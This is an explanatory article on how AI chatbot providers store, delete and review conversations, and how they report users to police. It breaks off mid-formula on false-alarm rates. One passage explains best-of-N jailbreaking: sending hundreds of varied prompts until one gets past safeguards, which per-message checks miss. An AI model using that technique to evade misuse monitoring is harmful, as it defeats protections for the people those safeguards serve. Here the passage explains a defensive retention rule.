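# Private chatbot conversation records: retention, access and ownership

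## What is a chatbot conversation record, and who holds it?

A chatbot conversation record is the stored text of what a person typed to a chatbot and what the chatbot replied, together with any files the person attached and the account data. The provider, the company that runs the chatbot (OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini), nearly always holds the fullest copy. Copies can also end up with the user, whose phone gives access to the whole history, or with an employer who pays for the account, the maker of an app that contains a chatbot, or contractors who work for the provider.

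Americans send millions of queries to chatbots each day. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes people using chatbots for companionship and for help with work and health, and cites surveys and company data suggesting that more people now ask them personal questions. Few of these conversations become public. Waldvogel and De Vynck, reporters for The Washington Post, searched public records and local news and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. The true number is higher, though unknown, because police and litigants do not have to present in court everything they collect.

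The rules described here are the providers' own, as they stood in 2026, and mainly those for users in the United States.

### From the keyboard to the server

A woman using ChatGPT on a personal account might write that her biopsy result has come back and that she has not told her husband, and attach a photograph of the hospital's letter. Her phone sends both to a data center, where OpenAI's servers run the model and return a reply. The servers need the message in readable form to do this. The messaging app Signal encrypts messages so that its own staff cannot read them. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* found no chatbot with equivalent encryption, since the company has to see a question to answer it.

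A chatbot provider needs access to a message only briefly to answer it. Storing the message is a separate decision, and providers store messages for several purposes, each of which can produce its own copy.

Some material stays on the device. The photograph of the letter remains in the phone's gallery whatever happens to the chat. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, the app can store chat titles locally, and taking a screenshot in the ChatGPT Classic version creates a temporary file. The upload can start before the user sends the message, so deciding not to send it may not prevent the upload.

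The main copy goes into the account history. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it stays there until the user deletes it, even if they archive the chat. The letter may also be saved in the Library, a file store separate from the conversation. If the woman had connected her email account, anything ChatGPT took from it and retained would be stored in the chat, and disconnecting the account would not remove it, according to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*.

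Another kind of record is memory, which carries facts from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* defines saved memories as details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember, or that ChatGPT saves unprompted as useful context. OpenAI stores them separately from the chat history, so a note that the user is awaiting cancer treatment could outlast the chat it came from.

Software at OpenAI also scans conversations for signs of danger and passes some of them to human reviewers. It would probably ignore the biopsy message but might flag one about suicide. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when the company's software flags a chat as a breach of its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the software's score for up to seven. The company may therefore still have the score five years after deleting the text.

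If the woman taps the thumbs-up on the reply, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training, even if she had opted out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation when a user rates a reply. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, call this practice deceptive because a reaction to one answer overrides the user's other privacy settings. OpenAI does publish the rule, but on a help page that few people will have open when they rate a reply.

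OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts for training unless the user opts out. The company says it first takes steps to "reduce" the personal information in the text. Names are easy enough to remove, but a combination of details, such as a rare diagnosis, a small town and a husband who does not know about it, might still point to one person. Google's staff disconnect a chat from the user's account before sending it to outside reviewers, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, but the reviewers may still see whatever the user wrote about herself.

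Google keeps encrypted backups so that it can recover from disasters. OpenAI also stores content on the systems of outside service providers, in the United States and abroad.

### What the delete button reaches

| Copy | What happens when the user deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| Account history | It disappears from view at once. OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase it from their servers within 30 days. |
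| Original files on the device | They stay. |
| Files in ChatGPT's Library | They stay unless the user deletes them too. OpenAI offers a checkbox for this in some cases. |
| Saved memory | It stays until the user deletes it separately. |
| Safety logs | Anthropic can keep flagged chats for years. OpenAI may keep content that it has banned. |
| Feedback files | Anthropic keeps them for a fixed term of years. |
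| De-identified copies | They stay. |
| Backups | They expire later, at Google after up to six months. |

Much of this follows from how the companies organize their storage. Chats and saved memories are stored separately, so a user has to delete each one, and deleting a memory leaves any mention of the same fact in past chats. Deleting an account's activity also misses de-identified copies, because a company finds a user's data by looking up the account. Google disconnects chats from accounts to hide users' identities from its reviewers, and it gives this missing connection as its reason for keeping reviewed chats after a user deletes their activity.

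Providers keep other copies because they want to or have to. A lawful subpoena can suspend deletion for one user. Mireshghallah and Li recount that in 2025 a federal court suspended deletion for ChatGPT's consumer users in general, through an order in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. That order has since ended. Even after erasing personal data, OpenAI keeps an audit record of each erasure request to show that it complied, according to the May 2026 version of its *US privacy policy*.

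A conversation that has already been used to train a language model can't be deleted from it like an entry in a database. During training, engineers run huge amounts of text through the model and, after each batch, adjust billions of numerical weights so that the model predicts that text slightly better. The effect of one conversation is spread across weights that all the other texts have also changed, so the only sure way to remove it is to train the model again without that conversation. Anthropic therefore promises to keep a deleted chat out of future training, but not out of training runs already in progress or finished models.

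Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI privacy from the past decade and argue that researchers have focused too much on this risk. They also include leaks of full stored transcripts through breaches or legal proceedings, in which the model plays no direct part. A user cannot erase a conversation that survives only in a model's weights, and it is almost useless to a court because nobody can extract a dated transcript with the user's name on it.

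### Content and non-content data

Content is what the user and the chatbot send each other, including files, images and audio. Non-content data shows who used the chatbot, when and from where. In OpenAI's privacy policy, this includes the name, contact and payment details on the account, the IP address and browser, the date and time of each request, and the device's type and approximate location. US law treats content and non-content data differently when the police ask for them.

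In practice, investigators want both content and non-content data. In Springfield, Missouri, someone damaged 17 cars in a campus parking lot one night in August 2025. According to the police report that Waldvogel and De Vynck cite, a student named Ryan Schaefer wrote to ChatGPT at around 3:47 that morning about having smashed several cars, and later asked whether anyone could know it was him. He later pleaded guilty. His words are content, while the time, which ties them to that night, is non-content data.

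The distinction between a chat's content and its metadata is not always clear. A title that labels a chat may also reveal what the conversation was about. Location can appear in either. Google coarsens the location it stores with a Gemini chat to an area of more than three square kilometers with at least 1,000 users, but if a user asks about nearby restaurants and the reply names her city, the city is in the text of the chat.

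### Consumer, workplace and developer accounts

On a consumer account, free or paid, the user decides what to delete and whether to allow training, within the limits above. A workplace account in effect belongs to the employer. OpenAI warns in its privacy policy that administrators of a business account may be able to read its members' chats, and Google tells people with work or school accounts that they may not even be able to see how long their chats are kept. By default, the provider does not train on what employees write, but the employer may still be able to read it, including a question about a diagnosis.

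Developer accounts use an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send prompts to the model and receive replies. Someone who talks to a shop's help assistant or a small companion app may be using a large model this way without knowing it. Two companies then handle the conversation. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days, and some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store them after it has replied. Neither arrangement prevents the app's maker from keeping its own log for as long as it likes. Anyone who later looks for the record, such as a detective or a parent, has to work out which company has it.

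### How these records differ from search logs

Search engines have kept logs of personal questions for decades, and police already use them. Michael Price, litigation director of the Fourth Amendment Center at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told The Washington Post in August 2026 that a chat gives investigators more: "the whole prompt and the background you provided and the back and forth." Investigators reading a search log have to guess why a person typed a few words, while chat users tend to explain why they are asking.

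One of the Post's cases shows the kind of thing people explain to chatbots. A teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. had sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over what he described as social media addiction. In October 2024 he told ChatGPT that his father had asked what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't, and he wanted to know what his father meant. He probably wouldn't have typed that question into a search engine. The companies' lawyers put his chats into the court record, which therefore includes his account of what his father said, although his father had typed nothing.

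A transcript does not always show what a person intended, so Price goes too far when he adds that a chat leaves no guessing about it. People write fiction with chatbots, make jokes, test the software and ask on behalf of friends. Price works for an organization that wants stronger protection for such records, though people who view them from the investigators' side consider them just as valuable. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity expert and attorney, told CNN in a report that ABC17 News carried that chats with AI are "like a treasure trove" for law enforcement.

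A chat record also contains the chatbot's answers, whereas a search log shows what someone looked for and perhaps which public page they opened. Because a chatbot writes its reply for one person at one moment, there may be no other evidence of what it said if the record is lost.

### Records of actions

Until recently, these records held mostly text. Agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks in a browser or in the user's accounts, add a log of their actions. ChatGPT's agent works by taking screenshots of a virtual browser window, and OpenAI keeps those screenshots and the agent's browsing history with the conversation until the user deletes the conversation. The agent does not capture passwords that the user types while controlling the browser herself. Google's equivalent collects screenshots and cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in to a website.

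In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer. They connect easily to more than 4,000 apps, according to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. In one of the examples given there, a dot detects a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot needs information about the purchase to do this, and the shop also ends up with a record of the request.

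Another feature, Computer History, records what a user does on her computer if she switches it on. *Dear diary*, a review by the security company Kaspersky, describes it as logging window titles and the names of sites and files, but not the images or audio themselves. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects agents and similar tools to make a person's "entire world" available to the police. How far that happens will depend on what the companies choose to store.

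### Two hypothetical cases

The woman with the biopsy result regrets the chat and deletes it the next morning. She wants to keep her job and to tell her husband in her own time. OpenAI should have nothing left of her message within about a month if she also finds and deletes the saved memory and the copy of the letter in the Library, had already turned off the use of her chats for training, and never rated a response with a thumbs up or down. The exception is if a legal or security hold applies. She wants the text gone, and nobody else has an obvious claim to it.

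Suppose a 22-year-old man dies by suicide, and a friend tells his parents that he talked to ChatGPT every night of his last week. They want to know what he wrote and, even more, what the chatbot wrote back, but he deleted each conversation the same night. By the time they have buried him, found a lawyer and written to OpenAI, the 30-day deletion period may have ended. If he allowed training, a de-identified copy may still exist, but with nothing to connect it to him. Otherwise, his parents may have to rely on whatever OpenAI's safety software flagged, if it flagged anything.

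## How long does each provider keep conversations?

Google generally takes about two months to erase a deleted chat, compared with 30 days for OpenAI. The parents in the second case would therefore have had about twice as long to ask for their son's last chats if he had used Gemini. If a user deletes nothing, Google removes chats after 18 months by default, while OpenAI sets no limit.

These periods come from the companies' own rules for personal accounts. The retention page in OpenAI's help center has no fixed date, but OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on August 24, 2026, sets the same 30-day period for deleted chats. Anthropic's periods date from July 2026 and Google's from October 2026.

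| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat the user never deletes | No limit | No expiry date given | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| From deletion to erasure | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | About two months; up to six in backups |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | No separate period given | 72 hours |
| Chats used for training | De-identified copies, no limit given | De-identified copies, up to 5 years | No separate period given; up to 3 years after human review |
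| Chats flagged for safety | No fixed limit for banned content | Text up to 2 years, software's scores up to 7 | Up to 3 years after human review; longer if needed to prevent abuse |
| Feedback | No fixed period given | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Training on by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Google also keeps a user's new chats for 72 hours if she has turned off Keep activity, the setting that controls both her saved history and the use of her chats for training. Turning it off also disconnects Gemini from services such as Google Workspace. If she later sends feedback on a reply, Google collects her chats from the previous 24 hours and may keep them for up to three years. No Gemini setting stops Google from turning her chats into anonymized data to improve its services.

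A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still draw on the user's saved memories if she allows it before the chat begins. If she saves the chat afterwards, OpenAI treats it as an ordinary chat and may use it for training, depending on her settings.

### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its models on a personal user's chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic (2025) then changed its consumer terms and used a pop-up to ask existing users whether they would allow training. After October 8, 2025, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. For users who allow training, the company extended retention to five years. The new terms cover new chats and any old ones that the user resumes.

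According to Anthropic's help page, the 30-day retention period begins when a user deletes a chat, and undeleted chats have no expiry date. Someone who refuses training and deletes nothing may therefore still find her chats in her history years later. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy as 30 days for users who refuse training and five years for everyone else, and the first half of that summary is misleading. Refusing training does keep her chats out of the de-identified training copy. A user who first agrees and later turns the setting off also keeps her earlier chats out of future training.

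Anthropic has shortened at least one retention period, cutting the time it keeps feedback and the attached data from ten years in 2024 to five years now.

### A chat deleted on September 10

Suppose a user writes a chat on September 1, 2026 and deletes it on September 10. It should be gone by these dates:

- **OpenAI:** October 10, 2026.
- **Anthropic:** October 10, 2026.
- **Google:** around November 10, 2026 on its main systems. Backups may hold the chat until March 10, 2027 if the six months start on the day of deletion, which Google does not specify.

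Google's two-month deletion period often includes up to a month for recovery, in case the user deleted something by accident. Its software may also check a storage system several times to confirm that everything is gone. Parents who wrote to OpenAI or Anthropic on November 1 would be three weeks too late to get the chat. Google might still have it, but might not agree to look for it.

If the user had written the same text in a temporary chat on September 1, Google should have erased it by September 4 and OpenAI by October 1. If she had used an ordinary chat and not deleted it, Google's software would start deleting it on March 1, 2028, and OpenAI would still have it after that date.

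The data could last beyond these dates, depending largely on what happened in the nine days before she deleted the chat. OpenAI may already have made a de-identified copy for training and unlinked it from her account, in which case the copy has no end date. If a Google reviewer had read the chat, Google could keep it until about September 2029. If she had rated a reply, Anthropic could keep the data that went with the rating until about September 2031. If Anthropic's software had flagged the chat, Anthropic could keep the text until September 2028 and the score until September 2033.

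Anthropic does not say when it erases the de-identified training copy of a deleted chat, but the latest date should be about September 2031.

A subpoena, a preservation order like the one against OpenAI in 2025, or an OpenAI ban on the content can also stop deletion. Google warns that outages and software bugs may delay deletion, so even its usual deletion dates are estimates.

### The Stanford study of six companies

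King and colleagues at Stanford University studied what companies tell users about the use of their chats. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. By some estimates, these companies had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The study covers only American companies, which leaves out Chinese providers. It also doesn't cover xAI, and the researchers excluded Character.AI as one of several firms whose staff a larger company had hired.

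The study covers 28 documents. The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service to collect the documents that users see when they sign up or change their settings. They sorted the provisions by hand instead of using language models, because they worried about errors, and a second researcher checked each person's work. The categories came mainly from California's consumer privacy law.

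The method can establish only what a company discloses. If a policy leaves out a practice, the company may not do it, or may do it without saying so. Amazon's privacy policy, for example, did not mention AI training, so the study relied on a notice in the Nova chatbot that Amazon might review and keep users' interactions to improve its AI models.

All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four appeared to include children's chats, though Google used teenagers' chats only if they had opted in. Microsoft was the only company to describe removing names, phone numbers and other personal details from chats before training. It also excluded the contents of uploaded files and the chats of logged-in users under 18.

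King and colleagues' findings on retention are less consistent. Their comparison table lists Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as not doing so. Elsewhere they write that all six appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's two-year limit on flagged chats and Google's three-year limit on reviewed ones, so the table is probably more accurate.

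Meta gave the vaguest retention period. It kept information "as long as we need it" to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own or others' interests. A Meta AI user who deleted a chat could not tell from this wording when Meta would erase it. King and colleagues also found no clear way for users to opt out of training.

Even a careful user would have had trouble finding the rules. OpenAI described its practices across at least six documents, and companies often put details about chatbots only in secondary pages. Most companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages.

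Anthropic's switch to training by default came after the May 2025 cutoff, but the researchers included it before publication. Google's main retention periods have not changed since then.

Under its European policy of August 2026, OpenAI can also use past chats to choose ads for people on its Free and Go plans if they consent. The company says it does not share the chats with advertisers. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users if that changed.

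### Workplace accounts

OpenAI's consumer privacy policy does not apply to accounts that an employer manages. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, the employer's administrator may be able to read, export, keep or delete the user's conversations. The administrator may also choose to share them with OpenAI for training. On the Enterprise plan, only the workspace owner can create credentials with the most sensitive permissions, so an ordinary administrator does not get those permissions automatically.

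On May 28, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded new wording on OpenAI's business privacy page that widened administrators' powers. OpenAI had previously told organizations that "only end users can view their conversations." Administrators can now "view, access, export, and delete" them, and they control retention, which was previously up to each employee. OpenAI may also now keep deleted chats beyond 30 days if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Previously, it allowed itself to do so only when the law required it.

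The page covers several business plans, which the change may not have affected equally. The old sentence about retention matches one that OpenAI used in 2025 for ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller organizations since renamed ChatGPT Business. Employees of those organizations probably lost the most control. OpenAI still says in its help center that each ChatGPT Business user has their own chat history and chooses what to share. That is true among colleagues, but an employee could easily take it to mean that her employer cannot see her chats.

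The Ledger's *OpenAI Gives Workspace Admins The Keys To Employee Chats*, a newsletter article on the same change, found nothing in OpenAI's policies to stop an employer from also training its own models on what employees had written.

In July 2026 OpenAI edited the retention sentence again, to say that administrators "can control" how long "your data" is kept. The earlier version said "workspace data." ConductAtlas suggests that the change might widen administrators' reach, but one missing word is weak evidence for that. The page also still carried the date January 8, 2026, which is a more practical problem because an employee who checked it would have concluded that nothing had changed since January.

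If a person opens her own ChatGPT account with a work email address and her employer later claims that email domain, the employer's administrator may gain access to the data in the account. OpenAI advises people to use a separate personal account for anything unrelated to work. Its account switcher lets them stay signed in to both accounts without moving chats between them.

Retention periods at work can be much longer than an employee expects. OpenAI's app listing on Slack, the workplace messaging service, gives 90 days as the minimum for a workspace. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an organization sets the period for its employees' Claude chats, although an employee can delete a chat sooner. When employees use Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on their own computers, Anthropic stores the transcripts for six years in the system that organizations use for compliance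 checks, unless the organization has set a shorter period.

### Zero data retention

Some businesses want the provider to keep no text. When a company builds an app on OpenAI's API, OpenAI normally logs the prompts and replies for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Under zero data retention, OpenAI leaves the content out of that log and ignores any request from the customer's software to store a reply. The model still processes each prompt. If the conversation needs a history, the customer's software can keep it and send it again with the next message.

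OpenAI has to approve each customer for the arrangement and makes approved customers responsible for their users' conduct. Anthropic offers it to organizations that apply through its sales team, but not to people on its consumer plans.

Both companies make exceptions for data that the law requires them to keep. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. Anthropic's two-year rule for flagged text applies even under zero data retention. Some features also need storage to work. For example, Anthropic keeps large batches of requests for 29 days. Its software does not stop zero-retention customers from submitting these batches, so a programmer could submit one without realizing that the agreement does not cover it.

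Starting June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Software that checks each message alone and then discards it can miss this pattern.

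Banks, healthcare providers and law firms objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that such businesses had been unable to adopt the models and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them.

In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected risk. The company was also developing a version that stores the text on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the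 plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

Anthropic followed on September 1 with a similar design, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer again stores the data, and alerts go to the customer's own staff. Anthropic planned to phase in the system starting in the fall and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready.

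Willing's headline overstates what Anthropic did. Anthropic still describes 30 days as the default minimum for these models, and its technical documentation applies the rule to the newer Fable 5.2 unless the company expressly authorizes an exception. Despite its own promise, OpenAI can withdraw a model from zero data retention for a particular customer, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read the content that its software flags.

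Under both new systems, the customer's cloud storage holds a record of the conversation. Even if OpenAI has no text, an investigator may still find the whole exchange at the bank or app maker that used the model.

### Why companies keep chats, and the case for keeping less

Providers keep ordinary chats partly because users want them to. People go back to old conversations, and a chatbot that remembers their preferences can save them from repeating themselves. Some also delete things by mistake, so Google allows time to recover them.

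Companies also want chats for training. King and colleagues quote Microsoft's argument that more varied conversations help its models serve more languages and cultures. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone," wording that King and colleagues consider a way to make people feel guilty about opting out. They add that most people keep default settings, so a company that trains on chats by default gets them from many users who have never thought about it.

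King and colleagues object to storing chats for years mainly because it conflicts with data minimization, a principle in California's privacy law that a company should collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose. They warn that the stored chats would attract hackers and give the company a detailed file on a person's life. They compare the practice to Google's former policy of keeping search queries indefinitely, which Google replaced in 2020 with a default of 18 months.

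Safety is a better reason than training for companies to keep conversations, because it requires records that outlast a single exchange. But Anthropic chose a 30-day period for businesses using its most powerful models, with longer periods only for flagged material and legal demands. Safety does not explain why a company would need to keep an unflagged personal chat for years. With the newer systems, a company can also search for misuse without holding readable text itself. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have designed these systems for organizations with their own cloud storage, which most individuals do not have.

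Shorter retention can also cause harm, which King and colleagues largely leave out. They count lawsuits among the dangers of long retention, but a lawsuit may be the only way for a bereaved family to learn what a chatbot told their child. If companies erased every unflagged chat after 30 days, the woman with the biopsy result would be safer even if she forgot to delete hers. But parents would lose their child's chats, even if the child had never deleted any, unless safety software had flagged them or the parents acted within that time.

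King and colleagues also propose that companies filter sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers and health data, out of chats by default, regardless of how long they keep the rest. Removing Social Security numbers would rarely matter to an investigation, but filtering health data might remove a user's statements about wanting to die.

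## Who at the company reads conversations, and when does it report a user to the police?

OpenAI reports some ChatGPT users to the police without being asked. Software flags conversations, trained reviewers read them, and the company investigates the most serious cases further before deciding whether to report the user. The rules described here are company policies as of late 2026, and the cases come from the United States, Canada and Brazil.

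### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on April 28, describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. It uses several kinds of software to scan what people write and how they behave. Classifiers score a text for how likely it is to break a particular rule. Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in steps, look for the same signs. Hash-matching turns a file into a short code and compares it with the codes of known illegal files. The company also uses blocklists and acts on reports from other people.

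When a conversation is flagged, a reviewer looks at the flagged messages, the conversation around them and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time, so one alarming sentence can lead the reviewer to much else that the user wrote. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules, or pass the case on for closer review.

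For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account, may ban the same person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder measures, such as warnings and limits on access. Users can appeal by email.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that, short of banning a user, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). If ChatGPT ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the account. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence.

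OpenAI does not report most cases, including most bans for violence, to anyone outside the company. Staff investigate a limited number more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria, and can consult mental health and behavioral experts. OpenAI may then report the user to the police.

### What counts as a reason to call the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." The user does not have to mention a target, a weapon or a date.

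In an earlier post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The April version broadens this by dropping "serious physical" and replacing "may refer" with "notify."

Neither version covers users who might harm only themselves. In the earlier post, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. ChatGPT directs these users to crisis lines and to people they trust. If a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents but does not show them the conversation. In April, it was also preparing a feature that lets adults name someone for OpenAI to contact. OpenAI would probably not have reported the 22-year-old in the first section's example, who talked to ChatGPT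 every night before his suicide, to the police, however plainly he wrote.

Anthropic gives itself more discretion than OpenAI to disclose user information. According to The Washington Post, it may disclose limited information if it has a "good-faith belief" that this is necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That wording covers property, which OpenAI's does not mention, and does not require the harm to be imminent. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies state what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or by what threshold. OpenAI has published more about its procedure, although the April post does not list its structured criteria.

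Child sexual abuse cases follow a separate route. OpenAI reports child sexual abuse material, and other signs that a child is in danger, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organization that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. A report may contain the illegal content and information about both the user and the child. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The number of users reported is probably lower, because one user or one file can lead to several reports. These reports outnumber referrals for violence, perhaps partly because software can recognize a known illegal image by its code, whereas a person has to judge whether a threat is serious.

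Until recently, OpenAI did not disclose how many violence referrals it made. In August 2026 a spokesperson declined to give Waldvogel and De Vynck the number. On October 30 the company disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or a little over two a day. Governments sent it 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI may now be volunteering information about violence more often than governments ask to read a chat.

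Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not break that number down by country or agency, give a figure for any earlier quarter, or state how many referrals led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report with "relevant data" every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing those figures. Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell how often it reports the wrong person.

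### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

The Next Web (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that around a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed flagged conversations in which Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence. Some of them saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations did not meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025.

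O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended the decision in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time. The employees and their leaders had looked at the same account and described it in much the same words, but reached opposite conclusions. The software had already flagged the account, so a better scanner would not have changed the outcome.

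O'Leary added that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would report the same account if it found it today. An attack that comes eight months after the messages is hardly imminent in the ordinary sense, so the company must now be willing to report people whose plans, if they have any, are a long way off. No one knows whether the police could have prevented the shootings if OpenAI had reported the account in June 2025.

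OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar without telling anyone, though she had worried its own staff, and then lost track of her. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system meant to detect returning offenders, but it found the account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shootings, and the company agreed to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence. It also agreed to work with the government on its criteria for referring users to the police. The letter sets no penalty for breaking these promises.

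Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a federal judge in California ordered most of the chats unsealed on December 3, over the company's objection.

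### Arrests that followed a report

A report from OpenAI led police in Florida to a woman in danger. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst, began writing to ChatGPT in March 2026 about his breakup with his girlfriend. His messages turned into threats to rape and kill her, and later into threats against her family. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to the police in Palm Beach County in May.

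Officers identified the woman and went to check that she was safe. They learned that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages since the breakup, and she had saved many screenshots. This gave them evidence from outside ChatGPT that he was already harassing her, and they treated the chats as a reason to take his threats more seriously.

Prosecutors charged Zhou with three felonies that together carried up to 25 years in prison. On August 13 he pleaded guilty to all three in return for eight years of probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today's coverage. The court withheld a formal finding of guilt, so he has no felony conviction on his record.

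The Brazilian case is less settled. OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo, and the FBI alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Accounts of what he wrote differ. Rijo cites a report that over two months he discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers, while Waldvogel and De Vynck say he wrote of wanting to hire a hit man to kill both him and the boy. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

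OpenAI linked to a news report on this case in October to support its statement that referrals help to disrupt "violent plots." An arrest shows that the authorities took the report seriously, but it does not establish that the man would have done anything.

A Florida officer who examined Zhou's chats noted that the file contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, and the Brazilian farmer's lawyer makes the same complaint about what investigators received from OpenAI. The user's messages may be enough for an officer who needs to find a possible victim quickly, but a court trying to decide what the user meant also needs the replies, since a violent sentence could be an answer to the chatbot's question or the next line of a story they were writing together. Without the replies, the police file also would not show whether the chatbot encouraged the user. To get them, the police would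 have to go back to the company, normally with a warrant.

Anthropic has made at least two such reports. Brinsa recounts that on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had neither arrested nor charged him. The case was awkward for Anthropic because it had to judge the credibility of a threat to its own staff.

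About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The sheriff said the woman had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

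### Why false alarms outnumber real threats

Real threats are rare in what people type, which limits what any scanner can do. Suppose users send one billion messages a day and one in a million contains a real threat. Suppose also that the software catches every threat and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other messages. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the software's accuracy.

It would flag 1,000 real threats and about one million harmless messages each day. Only one flag in a thousand would be real. The general formula for the share of flags that are real is

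share = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

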